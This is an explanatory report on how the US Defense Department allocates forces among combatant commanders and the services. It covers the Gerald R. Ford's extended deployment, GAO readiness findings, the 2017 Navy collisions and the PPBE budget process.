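A dispute five years later is easier to follow because the Navy's top officer announced his objection before the decision. The carrier Gerald R. Ford left Norfolk for Europe on 24 June 2025. In the autumn, the Secretary sent it back across the Atlantic to the waters off Venezuela, in Southern Command's region.

In January 2026, when the USS Gerald R. Ford had been away for more than 200 days, Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Chief of Naval Operations (CNO), told reporters at a Surface Navy Association symposium that the ship "would be an invaluable option for any military thing the president wants to do" (The War Zone, 2026). But he said that if this required an extension, it would get "some push back from the CNO".

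President Trump was then considering a military response to Iran's crackdown on protesters. Defense One's *CNO cautions against extending carrier's deployment for Iran ops* (2026) first suggested that Caudle might advise against sending any carrier to the Middle East, and later corrected this to the Ford alone. Caudle was objecting to the use of one ship that was already strained, and a service chief is responsible for a ship's crew and upkeep. Opposing the use of any carrier would have meant questioning the mission, which is up to the President, the Secretary and Central Command.

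Caudle's objection did not rule out sending a different carrier. The Abraham Lincoln, which had been operating in the Pacific, reached the Middle East in late January. His warning may have contributed to the choice of the Lincoln, but the ship was also available and close enough to move quickly. The public evidence fits either explanation.

After a short reprieve, the Ford received orders to go to the Middle East, Altman (2026) reported on 13 February in *Navy's Top Admiral Previously Said He Would "Push Back"*. The Aviationist's *USS Gerald R. Ford Ordered to the Middle East* (2026) noted that the move would be the ship's third Atlantic crossing of a deployment already in its eighth month. Caudle's public remarks changed after the extension. In U.S. Fleet Forces Command's 26 February press release, *USS Gerald R. Ford Crew Demonstrates Resilience, Readiness During Extended Deployment* (2026),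 he praised the crew's endurance and acknowledged that their sacrifice was "real".

This is what one would expect of a chief who argues before a decision and then carries it out. It does not show what he told the Secretary in private or whether he asked the Chairman to pass on a formal dissent, but the ship went regardless.

Members of Congress also pressed the Navy. In a letter of 19 March to the Secretary of the Navy, John Phelan, Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia, the Ford's home state, expressed deep concern that the deployment had been extended twice after the President ordered military action in the Caribbean and the Middle East (Sen. Kaine's office, 2026). Phelan was responsible for the ship's maintenance and the crew's welfare, so he could answer questions about the effects of the longer deployment, but he was outside the chain of command and had no authority to bring the ship home.

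The Ford returned in mid-May. According to a 14 July letter from Rep. Courtney's office (2026), its deployment lasted 326 days and included four Atlantic crossings and operations for both Southern and Central Command. That was 32 days longer than the Lincoln's deployment. About three months of the Ford's deployment came after the order that Caudle had said he would object to.

### Where the services have influence

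The Navy did not try to refuse in either dispute, and the Secretary or the President made the final decision in both. Caudle had said he would push back, but he never suggested he could stop the ship from going.

The services have more influence over details, especially for units that have not left home. The Navy had little influence in the case of the Ford because the ship was at sea, fully crewed and known to be working. Its main argument was about the crew and the next overhaul. The Secretary could fully accept that argument and still decide that Iran mattered more.

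Public disputes may also make the services look weaker than they are. If an Army major persuades Central Command to take two batteries instead of four, no one talks to reporters about it. A commander who expects the Army to object may never ask for the other two. The disputes that become public tend to involve famous ships, long deployments and presidential decisions, where a service is least likely to win.

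Other services' forces could replace only part of what a carrier does. The bombers that went to the Middle East in May 2019 could strike many of the same targets as the Lincoln's aircraft, but they needed airfields on land and the consent of the countries where those airfields were. A commander who wanted to launch aircraft without that consent still needed a carrier, which only the Navy had.

The Secretary can overcome some kinds of service resistance more easily than others. A Secretary who doubts a service's statement of risk need only ask more questions or get a second opinion. The Secretary can also order a unit to leave earlier, though it may arrive less prepared. A shortage of units is the hardest to fix, because the Navy needs years to build a carrier and Congress has to fund it. During a crisis, a Secretary who wants a twelfth carrier can only keep an existing one deployed longer.

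## What happened when demand for forces exceeded supply

When commanders ask for more units than the services have, the Secretary can leave requests unfilled or use the same units more heavily. Since 2001, Secretaries have done both. An unfilled request affects a commander at once, while heavier use harms the services more slowly, through worn equipment, missed training and tired people. Outsiders know about this harm largely through the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO's auditors see classified readiness ratings but can't publish them, so the public evidence consists mostly of deployment lengths, training records and repair delays.

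### Support troops for Iraq and Afghanistan

Between 2004 and 2006, the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan used about 138,000 to 160,000 American troops at a time. Commanders there needed military police, engineers, truck drivers and civil affairs soldiers, who deal with local officials and residents. Many soldiers with these skills were reservists.

GAO's *Force Structure* (2006) found that commanders' requirements initially exceeded the number of trained Army personnel available to deploy in at least nine fields, including transport, intelligence, medicine and communications. Between February 2005 and June 2006, auditors collected data from the commands that found units for the wars and attended the conferences where officers matched forces to requirements.

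Limits on calling up reservists made the shortage worse with each rotation. Under Pentagon policy, a reservist who had served 24 months in the current operations could not be called up involuntarily again. Senior officials also told the auditors that the policy was not to send any reservist to Iraq or Afghanistan involuntarily more than once. Every military police company that went in 2004 therefore reduced the supply for 2005.

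The Pentagon filled the gaps mainly by retraining people from other parts of the Army and from other services, and it relied on this more as the wars went on. The officers responsible had no database that linked people's skills to their past deployments, so they held months of conferences where representatives of the services compared what they knew. For example, the Army Reserve and National Guard could list the units that had not deployed, but did not know how many people in those units could still deploy.

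In the summer of 2005, the Secretary asked the Joint Staff what shortages to expect over the next two or three years. Its planners assumed that commanders would want the same support units in the 2007–2009 rotation as in the previous one, and compared that demand with the units likely to be available. They also wanted to estimate how many more units a change of policy would provide, but had detailed enough data only for civil affairs, where letting reservists return to serve their remaining months made more companies available. GAO concluded that the Pentagon was planning one rotation at a time and could not show Congress whether it needed a different mix of skills or a larger force. The Pentagon accepted the recommendations but objected to GAO's description of its planning process.

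In January 2007 the Pentagon dropped its 24-month cumulative limit on mobilizing reservists, according to *Military Readiness*, GAO testimony to the House Armed Services Committee (Pickup 2008). The limit had restricted the forces commanders could get, and the Pentagon dropped it because it interfered with the next rotation. The Army also lengthened tours in Iraq from six months to 12 and then to 15.

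Units at home made up much of the difference. The Army gave some of their equipment to units about to deploy, and it unloaded ships that held equipment for future emergencies. From February 2004, every combat training rotation at the National Training Center, the Army's large exercise ground in California, was a rehearsal for an assigned deployment, usually to Iraq or Afghanistan. Brigades had little time to practise large-scale combat against another army. The Army's chief of staff said units needed 18 months between deployments to complete full training, and few were getting that long. Pickup reported that deployed units still had high readiness ratings, while the ratings of units at home had fallen.

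Two years later the pattern had not changed. In the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *The Current Readiness of the U.S. Forces* (2010), Senator Evan Bayh described units at home as "billpayers" for those going abroad. General Peter Chiarelli, the Army's vice chief of staff, said one cause was the growing share of soldiers in Army units who could not deploy, which had risen from just under 10% in fiscal 2007 to 12% in fiscal 2009. To make up for them, the Army overfilled departing units with soldiers from units that were staying. He said that the Army had limited capacity for an unforeseen crisis and expected to recover by fiscal 2012 if demand fell as forecast. The Army could still respond to some emergencies. In January 2010, a brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division that had already served two tours in Afghanistan sent more than 3,000 people to Haiti within days of the earthquake.

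### How much of the demand the services met

Most of those troops had come home by 2015, but demand for some forces stayed high. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2016) draws on readiness data from 2008 to 2015 and interviews with the Joint Staff and six regional commands. The Navy had shrunk from 333 ships in 1998 to 272 but kept about 100 deployed, so the share deployed had risen from 30% to 37%. Many ships were staying out for nine months, when the Navy considered seven sustainable. The Air Force's fighter and bomber squadrons had fallen from 154 in 1991 to 64.

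Demand for the Army's combat brigades fell by more than two thirds after fiscal 2011, and their reported readiness improved from fiscal 2014 before levelling off. Demand for division headquarters, which each direct several brigades, stayed high. By August 2015 they were spending more time deployed than at home, while the Army's goal was to spend twice as long at home as deployed. These trends fit the view that heavy use lowers readiness, but budgets and training changed in the same years, so lower demand may not account for all of the brigades' improvement.

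Published figures on how much of the commanders' demand the services met seem to conflict. In *Putting Combatant Commanders on a Demand Signal Diet*, Eaglen (2020) reports that the Navy met about 44% of commanders' requests in 2015. Admiral William Moran, then the Navy's second most senior officer, told senators in February 2017 that the Navy could meet about 40% of regional commanders' demand. But GAO found that in fiscal 2015 the Secretary at least partly filled more than 90% of commanders' requirements.

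| Period | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---:|
| 2015 | Commanders' requests that the Navy met | About 44% |
| Fiscal 2015 | Requirements reaching the Secretary that received some or all of the forces | Over 90% |
| Early 2017 | Regional commanders' demand that the Navy could meet | About 40% |
| Early 2020 | Commanders' personnel requirements that the Army met | 60% |

The 90% figure includes requirements that were only partly met, so it would count a commander who asked for four ships and got one. It also covers only requirements that reached the Secretary, because the Pentagon does not track those that the services and commands settle earlier. The Navy's figures seem to cover demand more broadly, and its leaders quoted them while asking Congress for money.

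Neither kind of figure measures danger. Eaglen writes that the Navy thought it would need over 150 more ships to fill every request. If 272 ships had met 44% of demand by a simple count of ships, the Navy would have needed about 350 more. The percentage must therefore measure something else, and the list of requests behind it is not public. A commander who asked for five ships while expecting two would also lower the percentage without being any less safe.

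In 2014, the Joint Staff began a reform to bring requests closer to supply. It gave each force provider a ceiling, the most forces it could produce with current funding while still rebuilding readiness, and each regional command a floor, the minimum it needed for an initial response. Going above the ceiling required the Secretary's approval, which European Command officials told GAO made their requirements harder to fill. The number of requirements put to the Secretary fell by about a third between fiscal 2013 and 2015, but GAO found that the Pentagon was still filling most of them instead of making the choices that would have helped the services recover. GAO made this finding before fiscal 2017, the earliest the Pentagon expected to see the reform's full effect.

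### The collisions of 2017

On 17 June 2017, the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, killing seven sailors. On 21 August, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, killing ten. Both ships were based at Yokosuka, Japan, as was a cruiser that had run aground in January.

GAO had warned about these ships two years earlier. A ship based in the United States had time for training in its schedule before it deployed. The Navy counted ships based in Japan as permanently deployed, and planned their time differently, as Pendleton (2017), in *Navy Readiness*, showed senators:

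| Cruisers and destroyers | Maintenance | Training | Deployment | Ready after or between deployments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Based in the United States | 18% | 26% | 19% | 36% |
| Based in Japan | 33% | 0% | 67% | 0% |

The crews in Japan had to "train on the margins", as Navy personnel called it, fitting practice in while under way or during short stays in port. Certifications are the Navy's formal checks that a crew can do a task such as air defence or seamanship. In January 2015, 7% of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews in Japan had expired. By June 2017, 37% had expired, more than two thirds of them at least five months earlier. Defense Daily reported that eight of the 11 ships had an expired seamanship certification.

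The crews were also short of rest. The Navy's planning standard was an 81-hour week at sea, but a 2014 Navy study found that sailors often worked over 100 hours. Pendleton linked this partly to cuts in crew sizes in the early 2000s, which the Navy made to save money without analysis to support them. Ships were also wearing out. Among those based overseas, the average number of daily reports of faulty equipment more than doubled between 2009 and 2014.

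In 2015, GAO recommended a sustainable schedule for ships based abroad. The Pentagon agreed and said it had drawn up new schedules. But in August 2017, Pacific Fleet officials told GAO that the schedules for cruisers and destroyers in Japan were still under review.

The expired certifications are strong evidence that the fleet was overworked, but weaker evidence about what caused the collisions. Pendleton told senators he did not know the cause. The record of that hearing, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Recent U.S. Navy Incidents at Sea* (2017), includes the Navy's count of each ship's certifications on 1 August. The Fitzgerald held seven of 12 basic certifications and no advanced ones. The McCain held 11 of 12 basic certifications and four of ten advanced ones. Both ships had current certifications in navigation. Since the McCain collided despite holding nearly all its basic certifications,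 either the certifications were a poor guide to skill or something else went wrong.

The Navy's investigators judged both collisions avoidable. They found that the Fitzgerald's watch team had neglected basic seamanship and that the McCain's crew had become confused about which console controlled the steering. The Comprehensive Review of November 2017, led by Admiral Philip Davidson, found that risk had built up gradually in the western Pacific as ships took on missions with less time for training and repairs. In the Strategic Readiness Review that December, outside experts blamed a longer history in which a shrinking fleet kept up its presence abroad and leaders came to treat departures from the standards as normal. The National Transportation Safety Board, the civilian accident investigator, later attributed the Fitzgerald's collision mainly to the bridge team's failure to take early action.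 It listed the Navy's poor oversight of scheduling, training and fatigue among the contributing causes, which is the most direct official link between the ship's workload and its collision.

Senators also asked why no one had refused. Admiral John Richardson, then Chief of Naval Operations, described a "can-do" culture in which "Nobody wants to raise their hand". When a certification expired, the ship could get an extension through a discussion or a paper review, called a risk mitigation plan. Richardson said such extensions had become pervasive over two years and compared this to a frog in slowly heating water. He said the Navy had sometimes told a combatant commander to wait because a force could not train in time.

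Richardson did not blame the commanders for the collisions. He said the Navy had more control over operational and schedule pressure than over its budget, and would have to operate safely even if Congress gave it only one ship. Several senators put more weight on automatic spending cuts and late budgets, and Richardson agreed that these made everything harder.

The Navy itself had planned the schedules without training time and approved the extensions. The ships belonged to the Pacific Fleet, whose admiral answered to the Navy for their upkeep and to Pacific Command for their missions. Nobody outside the Navy had to overrule an objection, because the Navy had already failed to maintain its own standard.

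After the collisions, the Navy used its control over certification much more firmly. Only the Pacific Fleet's commander could now approve a waiver. A new headquarters in Japan took over training and certification, and ships that failed an inspection were to get no missions until they passed. The Maritime Executive reported that the share of Japan-based warships with lapsed certifications fell from 41% in September 2017 to 9% in November 2018. A service can therefore withhold an unready ship from a commander without disputing the mission, if its own officers are willing to fail the ship. Congress added a firmer limit in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, which bars the Navy from basing a ship overseas for more than ten years at a time.

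### Readiness since the collisions

The Navy found maintenance delays harder to fix than training. Between fiscal 2011 and 2016, according to Pendleton, 107 of 169 surface ships overran their planned maintenance by a total of 6,603 days, the equivalent of having three ships always out of service. GAO's *Navy and Marine Corps* (2018) reported that the Navy had made significant progress on training but had persistent maintenance and personnel problems. According to the summary reprinted by Professional Mariner, the Navy had finished only 30% of ship maintenance on time since fiscal 2012.

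Crews were still overworked several years later. In March 2022, House members questioned Navy officials about a new GAO report on crew shortages, poor training and low morale. Stars and Stripes (2022) said the report echoed the findings after the collisions. In September 2024, GAO reported that the Navy was short of nearly 14,000 enlisted sailors on its carriers, surface ships and attack submarines. One respondent quoted by Stars and Stripes (2024) said that capable sailors who do a lot of maintenance "get burned out" and leave for better pay. Others said that online courses had not prepared them to find faults in real equipment. That December, GAO reported that half of the Navy's 32 amphibious ships, which carry Marines, were in poor condition.

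Army units also spent less time at home between deployments than the Army wanted. Its ideal ratio of time deployed to time at home was 1:3. Eaglen cites a ratio of about 1:1.2 in 2018, and an average below 1:2 in early 2020 for division headquarters, combat brigades, aviation brigades and Patriot battalions.

Some ships' deployments are still long, according to the latest public figures. The Gerald R. Ford spent 326 days at sea on a deployment that ended in May 2026, well over three months longer than the seven-month standard. One carrier is weak evidence about the whole fleet, and the Pentagon does not publish the readiness ratings that would show whether most units have improved.

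### Who pays for a deployment

The commander who requests a force does not pay for it. Suppose Central Command asks to keep a destroyer for another two months. The Navy buys the fuel and spare parts and may have to renegotiate the ship's place at a shipyard. The crew misses two months at home, and another commander may get the next destroyer late. Central Command's budget hardly changes. Eaglen cites an estimate by the budget analyst Russell Rumbaugh that combatant commanders control about $4.5 billion, or 0.7% of the defence budget.

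The services' control over funding gives them some protection. Army Lieutenant Colonel Heather Reed argues in *Advantages of Assigning Forces* (2016) that because the services prepare most of the Pentagon's budget, including the funds for using forces, a joint commander cannot employ a unit without coordinating with its service and making sure there is money. This protection works best for planned activities, such as exercises. When the Secretary orders an unplanned deployment, the service has to find the money in its existing accounts or wait for more. Caitlin Lee, writing in War on the Rocks, warns that such deployments can drain operations and maintenance funds at the expense of future forces.

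During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, Congress covered much of the extra expense. By September 2007 the Pentagon had reported obligating about $492 billion for operations since 2001, according to Pickup. That money could replace damaged trucks but not the months a brigade had missed at the National Training Center. At the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, Richardson said the Navy likewise could not recover flying and steaming hours lost in basic training.

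The Joint Staff now estimates the cost of each change to the allocation plan so the Secretary can consider it before deciding. The commander does not pay that cost. The easiest costs to estimate, such as fuel and transport, may not be the most important. The cost of losing a mechanic who leaves the Navy two years later is much harder to estimate.

### Why commanders keep asking

Combatant commanders have good reasons to ask for more forces. They answer to the President and the Secretary if a mission fails, and if an attack killed people at a base without air defences, the commander would have to explain the gap to Congress and the families of the dead. Rob Wittman, a Republican congressman from Virginia, has criticised the number of extra requests but partly defended the commanders to Federal News Network. He said that they read daily intelligence about threats, and that working out the forces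 to meet those threats is a natural part of their job. He wanted them to stay candid. A commander who spares the services by asking for less than the mission needs is making a decision about risk that belongs to the Secretary.

The demand may also come from above the commander, since the President and the Secretary set the missions that respond to threats. European Command officials told GAO that Russian aggression had been the main reason their needs had grown since February 2014, and Pacific Command officials cited North Korea and China. Lee argues in War on the Rocks that the Pentagon's strategic guidance has given forces many broad tasks without tying them to workable plans. A commander told to reassure allies, train partners and deter an enemy can reasonably ask for units to do all three.

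Members of Congress also contribute to the demand for forces. Eaglen, who wants commanders to ask for less, notes that lawmakers challenged a review of Africa Command in 2020 and worried about plans to withdraw troops from Germany and Afghanistan. A commander could not easily drop a mission that Congress was trying to keep.

The claim that requests keep growing is less certain than the claim that they exceed supply. When his interviewer asked how far extra requests went beyond the yearly plan, Wittman gave no figure and said his impression of a significant increase was anecdotal. GAO had reported in 2016 that overall demand had been falling since 2013, mainly because of the withdrawals from Iraq and Afghanistan, though demand for some units remained high.

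### Making commanders ask for less

Eaglen proposes that leaders test each request for forces against the National Defense Strategy, and either end low-ranking missions or hand them to another organisation or an ally. She focuses on presence missions, in which forces go abroad to reassure allies or deter enemies without fighting, because these have multiplied and there is no obvious point at which a commander has enough of them. She adds that the services should also refuse more of their own lower-priority work.

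In 2021, more than a dozen House members, led by Wittman and Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a similar argument to Secretary Lloyd Austin and his deputy. In a letter reported by Inside Defense, they wrote that commanders had "few incentives to be frugal" and should manage with the forces already approved for them. They also objected to how many requests for additional forces the Secretary had approved, and asked the Pentagon for detailed information on how it allocates those forces.

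Lee objects that a rule limiting the Secretary or the commanders would either be ignored or make it harder to move forces quickly in a crisis. She also thinks commanders will not curb their requests while nothing rewards them for doing so. She would instead make them justify requests with better evidence, such as how an adversary behaved after earlier deployments, and show everyone how a move would affect the rest of the force. Indo-Pacific Command was already using machine learning to look for such patterns. Lee acknowledges that this is difficult because deterrence depends on what foreign leaders think, and they may misrepresent it.

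The 2014 ceilings seem to give the services limited protection because the Secretary can waive them. They only require the Secretary to make a decision, and in fiscal 2015 the Secretary still approved most requirements at least in part. A ceiling that the Secretary could not waive would protect the services much better, but it would prevent a civilian leader from sending available forces to an emergency. Congress has not imposed one.

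### Assigning more forces permanently

Reed, by contrast, wants to give the commands more forces of their own. In 2011 the Pentagon closed Joint Forces Command, which had held most units based in the continental United States, and those units went back to their services. Reed argues that this left them exposed to requests from the commands. If Central Command asks for a service-retained brigade that is ready, the Army has no competing mission to cite. If the brigade belonged to European Command, that command's general could object, and the Secretary would have to weigh one commander's need against another's. She expects giving the commands more forces to lead to fewer temporary moves and healthier units.

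Her plan would also change the commanders' role in budgeting. Forces are allocated about two years ahead at most, while the services plan spending over five. A commander with forces assigned long term, and money to use them, could plan on the services' timetable and negotiate with them earlier. Staff officers who had served in an assigned division would know the region's needs when they later worked in the Pentagon.

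Reed expects the services to worry about losing control, and she answers several of their objections. Assignment would not move a unit to another base, and its service would still administer it. The unit's readiness would still rise and fall with the service's training cycle, and the Secretary could still lend it elsewhere in a crisis.

Events before and after her article give reasons to doubt her argument. Joint Forces Command still held most US-based units when support troops ran short in Iraq and Afghanistan, so assignment did not keep demand within supply. Reed could reply that Joint Forces Command had no region to defend and therefore little reason to hold on to its units. The ships in Japan are harder for her to explain, because they were assigned to Pacific Command, which had a region and many missions, and their crews had no protected training time. Assignment may protect a unit from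 other commanders' demands but leave it more exposed to those of its own commander.

Congress moved in the other direction later in 2016, when it dropped the "all forces" requirement from Title 10.

### Reporting to Congress

Lee also asked for a yearly report and a briefing by the Secretary to Congress, as House and Senate bills had proposed in 2021. Congress had already included a version of the bills in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2022, signed in December 2021, though Lee treated them as pending in her March 2022 essay in War on the Rocks. The act requires a classified report and briefing on the allocation plan each year through 2024. The briefing must cover major departures from the plan and the reasons for them, including requests for forces.

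This is the least disruptive of the proposals, since it takes no forces from a commander and no authority from the Secretary. It lets lawmakers see whether many small decisions add up to the strategy they were told about. But a report on last year's changes arrives after the forces have moved, and because it is classified, members cannot use its details to argue in public.

Good data would make the reports more useful, but the Pentagon has struggled to produce it. Lee notes that an initiative to combine the services' records on the location, readiness and availability of forces was still incomplete more than 15 years after it began. The officers who matched support troops to Iraq rotations in 2005 also lacked this kind of information.

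According to Pendleton, by September 2017 the Pentagon had generally agreed with 14 GAO recommendations on Navy readiness and related problems but had carried out only one of them. Congress had received the warning about training in Japan two years before the collisions.

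## How commanders try to influence service budgets

The number of destroyers and Patriot battalions that commanders can compete for this year depends on budgets the services proposed years ago. A commander who wants the services to buy something different has to influence PPBE, the Pentagon's budget process. Commanders can mostly only advise, while the services write the proposals and later spend the money.

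According to McGarry (2022), in *DOD Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE)*, a study for Congress, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara introduced the first version of the process in 1961, partly to gain control over budgets that the military departments had drawn up with more autonomy. Commanders still depend on the Secretary's office to use the process to restrain the services.

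In the planning phase, the Under Secretary for Policy drafts the Defense Planning Guidance, in which the Secretary tells the services what to prepare for. In programming, each service turns the guidance into a program objective memorandum, a five-year proposal for forces, people and money. The Secretary's office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE) reviews the proposal. In budgeting, the Pentagon's Comptroller checks the detailed estimates for the first year and assembles the department's part of the President's request. In execution, the services spend what Congress has appropriated and can move limited sums between programs.

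The cycles overlap, so in October 2026 the Pentagon is starting fiscal 2027, reviewing the services' plans for 2028 and working on commanders' needs for 2029. The approximate calendar for the 2029 budget is below, though late budgets and new administrations often shift it.

| Approximate date | Step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Summer to autumn 2026 | Commands submit their priority lists | Each combatant commander |
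| Autumn 2026 to early 2027 | Joint Staff assesses gaps and the Chairman recommends priorities | Chairman, with the service vice chiefs |
| Early 2027 | Planning guidance goes to the services | The Secretary |
| Spring to summer 2027 | Services write their five-year proposals | Service secretaries and chiefs |
| Autumn 2027 | Pentagon reviews the proposals | Deputy Secretary |
| February 2028 | President sends the budget to Congress | The President |
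| February to September 2028 | Hearings, authorisation and appropriation | Congress |
| From 1 October 2028 | Services spend the money | Services, within limits set by Congress |

### One gap on its way to a budget

Suppose Central Command uses eight airfields and can stop cheap attack drones at only three of them. Each of the other five needs a $120 million set of radars, jammers and interceptors, so protecting them all would cost $600 million. The Army buys this equipment.

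The commander starts by putting the gap on an **integrated priority list**, the command's annual ranking of its capability gaps. The Army War College's *Integrated Priority Lists (IPLs)* advises commanders to include only critical issues that need the attention of the Secretary or the Chairman, and to keep the list within realistic funding limits. The commander might leave the drone gap off the list to make room for a shortage of missile interceptors, without anyone outside the command knowing.

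Joint Staff specialists then compare the lists from all the commands in the **capability gap assessment**. They might find that an existing program will close the gap, or that Central Command could park its aircraft at fewer airfields. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, made up of the service vice chiefs and led by the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reviews the findings. The Army's vice chief therefore has a say in whether the gap is serious enough to justify Army spending.

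If the gap gets through review, the Chairman may include it in the **Chairman's Program Recommendation**, which advises the Secretary on what the planning guidance should emphasise. The Chairman must choose among the needs of eleven commands. If the Chairman leaves a gap out, the commander can still raise it with the Secretary, but doing so uses up some goodwill and part of a short meeting.

The more specific the Secretary's guidance is, the less choice it leaves the Army. An instruction to "improve the defence of overseas airfields" would let the Army choose the airfields and the year, while an instruction to fund five sets by 2030 would leave it little choice. The Secretary has reason to avoid giving many such exact instructions, because a long list would amount to writing the Army's budget without the Army's knowledge of what else would have to be cut.

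The commander is most likely to lose part of a request when the Army writes its own proposal. Army planners weigh the drone defences against tanks, barracks and pay. They might fund two sets in 2029 and the other three in 2033, the last year of the plan. The plan would then cover all five sets, but the Army writes a new five-year plan every year and can move the last three to 2034 the next summer. US Army Central can argue within the Army for an earlier date, but it competes with every other Army headquarters.

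After the services submit their proposals, the Chairman compares them with the commanders' needs in the **Chairman's Program Assessment**. The Vice Chairman and the Joint Staff's J-8 director can use this assessment to argue the commands' case in the program review. McGinn and colleagues note that the commands can also join the working groups that CAPE runs. The Deputy Secretary chairs the senior meeting that resolves issues the working groups can't.

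Central Command might ask during the review to move the other three sets forward to 2029. That would take $360 million from something else in the first year, and the Army knows best what the cut would damage. The Deputy Secretary might compromise by adding one set, which would give the command drone defences for six of its eight airfields.

The White House budget office can still change the request, and Congress can cut it or add to it. If Congress is late with its appropriations, it usually passes a temporary measure that funds existing programs but generally doesn't allow new ones to start, so the drone defences would have to wait.

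The commander's funding is more secure once Congress has appropriated it. According to McGinn and colleagues, a program office can shift only $15 million without going back to Congress, and even that requires approval from senior acquisition officials. The Army therefore could not quietly spend the money for a $120 million set on something else. The same limit makes it hard for the Army to switch to a better interceptor if the drones change in the meantime, as they probably would. A list submitted in August 2026 would come about 26 months before the start of fiscal 2029, and the manufacturer would not have started work by then.

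### What happened to the lists in 2025

The lists and the gap assessment were part of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), the Pentagon's process for approving joint requirements. On 20 August 2025 the Secretary, Pete Hegseth, and his deputy ordered the system abolished within 120 days and gave the job of setting requirements back to the services, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council now ranks "Key Operational Problems" each year. In November, Hegseth sent the Pentagon's leaders and the combatant commanders a follow-up memorandum, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025).

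Combatant commands still draw up priority lists. General Stephen Whiting, the head of Space Command, presented his command's list for fiscal 2029 to 2033 at a symposium on 12 August, ExecutiveGov reported. His top needs included weapons for use in space and ways to counter large groups of satellites in low orbit. By making the list public, he also told Congress and industry what he wanted, which the internal process would not have done.

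It is less clear whether the gap assessment will continue. The rules that described it were part of the abolished system, and the yearly ranking of operational problems largely overlaps with it. The Joint Staff could still compare the commands' lists as an input to that ranking, but a commander can no longer cite the old published procedure to insist on it. Bill Greenwalt, a former Pentagon official, raised a related concern in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025), saying it was unclear how a new office for testing and integrating technology would take account of commanders' needs.

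### The commander's own money

A regional commander has some money that doesn't depend on winning these arguments, but it pays for running the command. McGinn and colleagues report that in fiscal 2023 Congress provided Indo-Pacific Command with about $79 million for core operations and $344 million for direct support to its missions. The total, $423 million, was about a quarter of the price of one destroyer. Even this money reaches the command through the Navy's Pacific Fleet.

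During the year, a commander can ask the Chairman for money from the Combatant Commander Initiative Fund to meet unplanned needs, such as an extra exercise or an urgent improvement to a base's defences. The Chairman decides who gets the money, so the commander doesn't have to go through the services. However, section 166a of Title 10 bars the Chairman from using the fund for anything that Congress has refused to authorise.

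In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024, Congress also made small emergency purchases easier by letting a commander request authority for rapid contracting without going through the service that supports the command. McGinn and colleagues doubt that this changes much, because a qualified contracting office still has to handle the purchase. The authority might pay for generators or fencing, but five sets of drone defences would far exceed it.

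### Asking Congress

Commanders can also make their case to Congress, which appropriates the money. They testify each spring at hearings on their command's "posture", host congressional delegations and keep staff for dealing with Congress. In April 2026 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads Indo-Pacific Command, told senators in his written statement, *U.S. Indo-Pacific Command Posture*, that all four lines of effort in the National Defense Strategy come together in his region (Paparo, 2026). He was describing strategy, but the point also supports a larger share of the budget for the region.

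The **unfunded priorities list** is a more specific request, covering items that the President's budget left out. Congress asked for such lists in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2013 and made them compulsory in the act for fiscal 2017. The U.S. Code's *Unfunded priorities of the armed forces and combatant commands* requires the service chiefs and combatant commanders to send their lists to the Secretary, the Chairman and the congressional defence committees within ten days of the President's budget. An item qualifies only if it meets a need in a commander's war plan or another validated requirement.

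The requirement was still in force in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Then-Secretary Lloyd Austin said in 2023 that he would support repealing it. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Pramila Jayapal introduced repeal bills, but neither got out of committee. Warren argued that the Pentagon should put its priorities in its budget. Supporters reply that Congress needs to know which risks the budget leaves open. General Mark Milley, when he was Chairman, told lawmakers that the lists gave them flexibility.

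To make the lists easier to compare, Congress required the Secretary to rank every item by how much risk it would reduce. For fiscal 2024 and 2025, the Secretary instead sent letters stating that nothing on the lists was a higher priority than what was already in the President's budget. That position is defensible for the person who approved the budget, but the letters did not give Congress the ranking it had required.

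GAO's *Defense Budget*, published in September 2025, examined 87 lists for fiscal 2020 to 2025 and counted more than 1,600 items worth $134 billion, or about 3% of the Pentagon's requests over the period. The services accounted for $91.8 billion of the total, and the commands for $31.3 billion.

The commands' share has grown, largely because of Indo-Pacific Command, which listed $3.5 billion for fiscal 2024 and $11 billion for fiscal 2025. Its officials told GAO that earlier commanders had submitted only the items they considered most important, while the new leadership submitted everything. The increase is therefore weak evidence that the region became more dangerous or the budget less generous that year.

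Unfunded priorities lists can lead Congress to add money. GAO linked unfunded priorities at 11 organisations to budget lines, and about half of those lines received more than the President had requested. For fiscal 2020 to 2024, the Air Force requested $30.4 billion for activities linked to its unfunded priorities, listed another $15.3 billion as unfunded and received $6.5 billion more than it requested. These figures overstate the lists' effect, because Congress also adds money for its own reasons. In fiscal 2023, the Air Force listed $858 million for F-35 fighters and Congress added $819 million, but Air Force officials said $115 million of that was unrelated to the list.

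Congress may also buy something different from what an officer asked for. The Marine Corps once listed two F-35B aircraft and spare parts, and Congress funded four aircraft and no spare parts.

Commanders are at a further disadvantage because they ask for things that other organisations buy. Indo-Pacific Command officials told GAO that the services own almost all the items on their list, and that they can't always see why a service left an item out of its budget. Northern Command couldn't name the account for its only fiscal 2025 item because the service had not published its detailed budget by the ten-day deadline. A member of Congress who wants to fund such an item may have to ask the service which account the money should go to.

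Recent lists have varied widely in size. For fiscal 2026, Pentagon organisations submitted lists worth $53.7 billion. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that five of the commands asked for $13.15 billion, including nearly $12 billion for Indo-Pacific Command. The Senate Appropriations Committee recommended more than $20 billion for items on the lists, but the final act did not fully fund most of the items.

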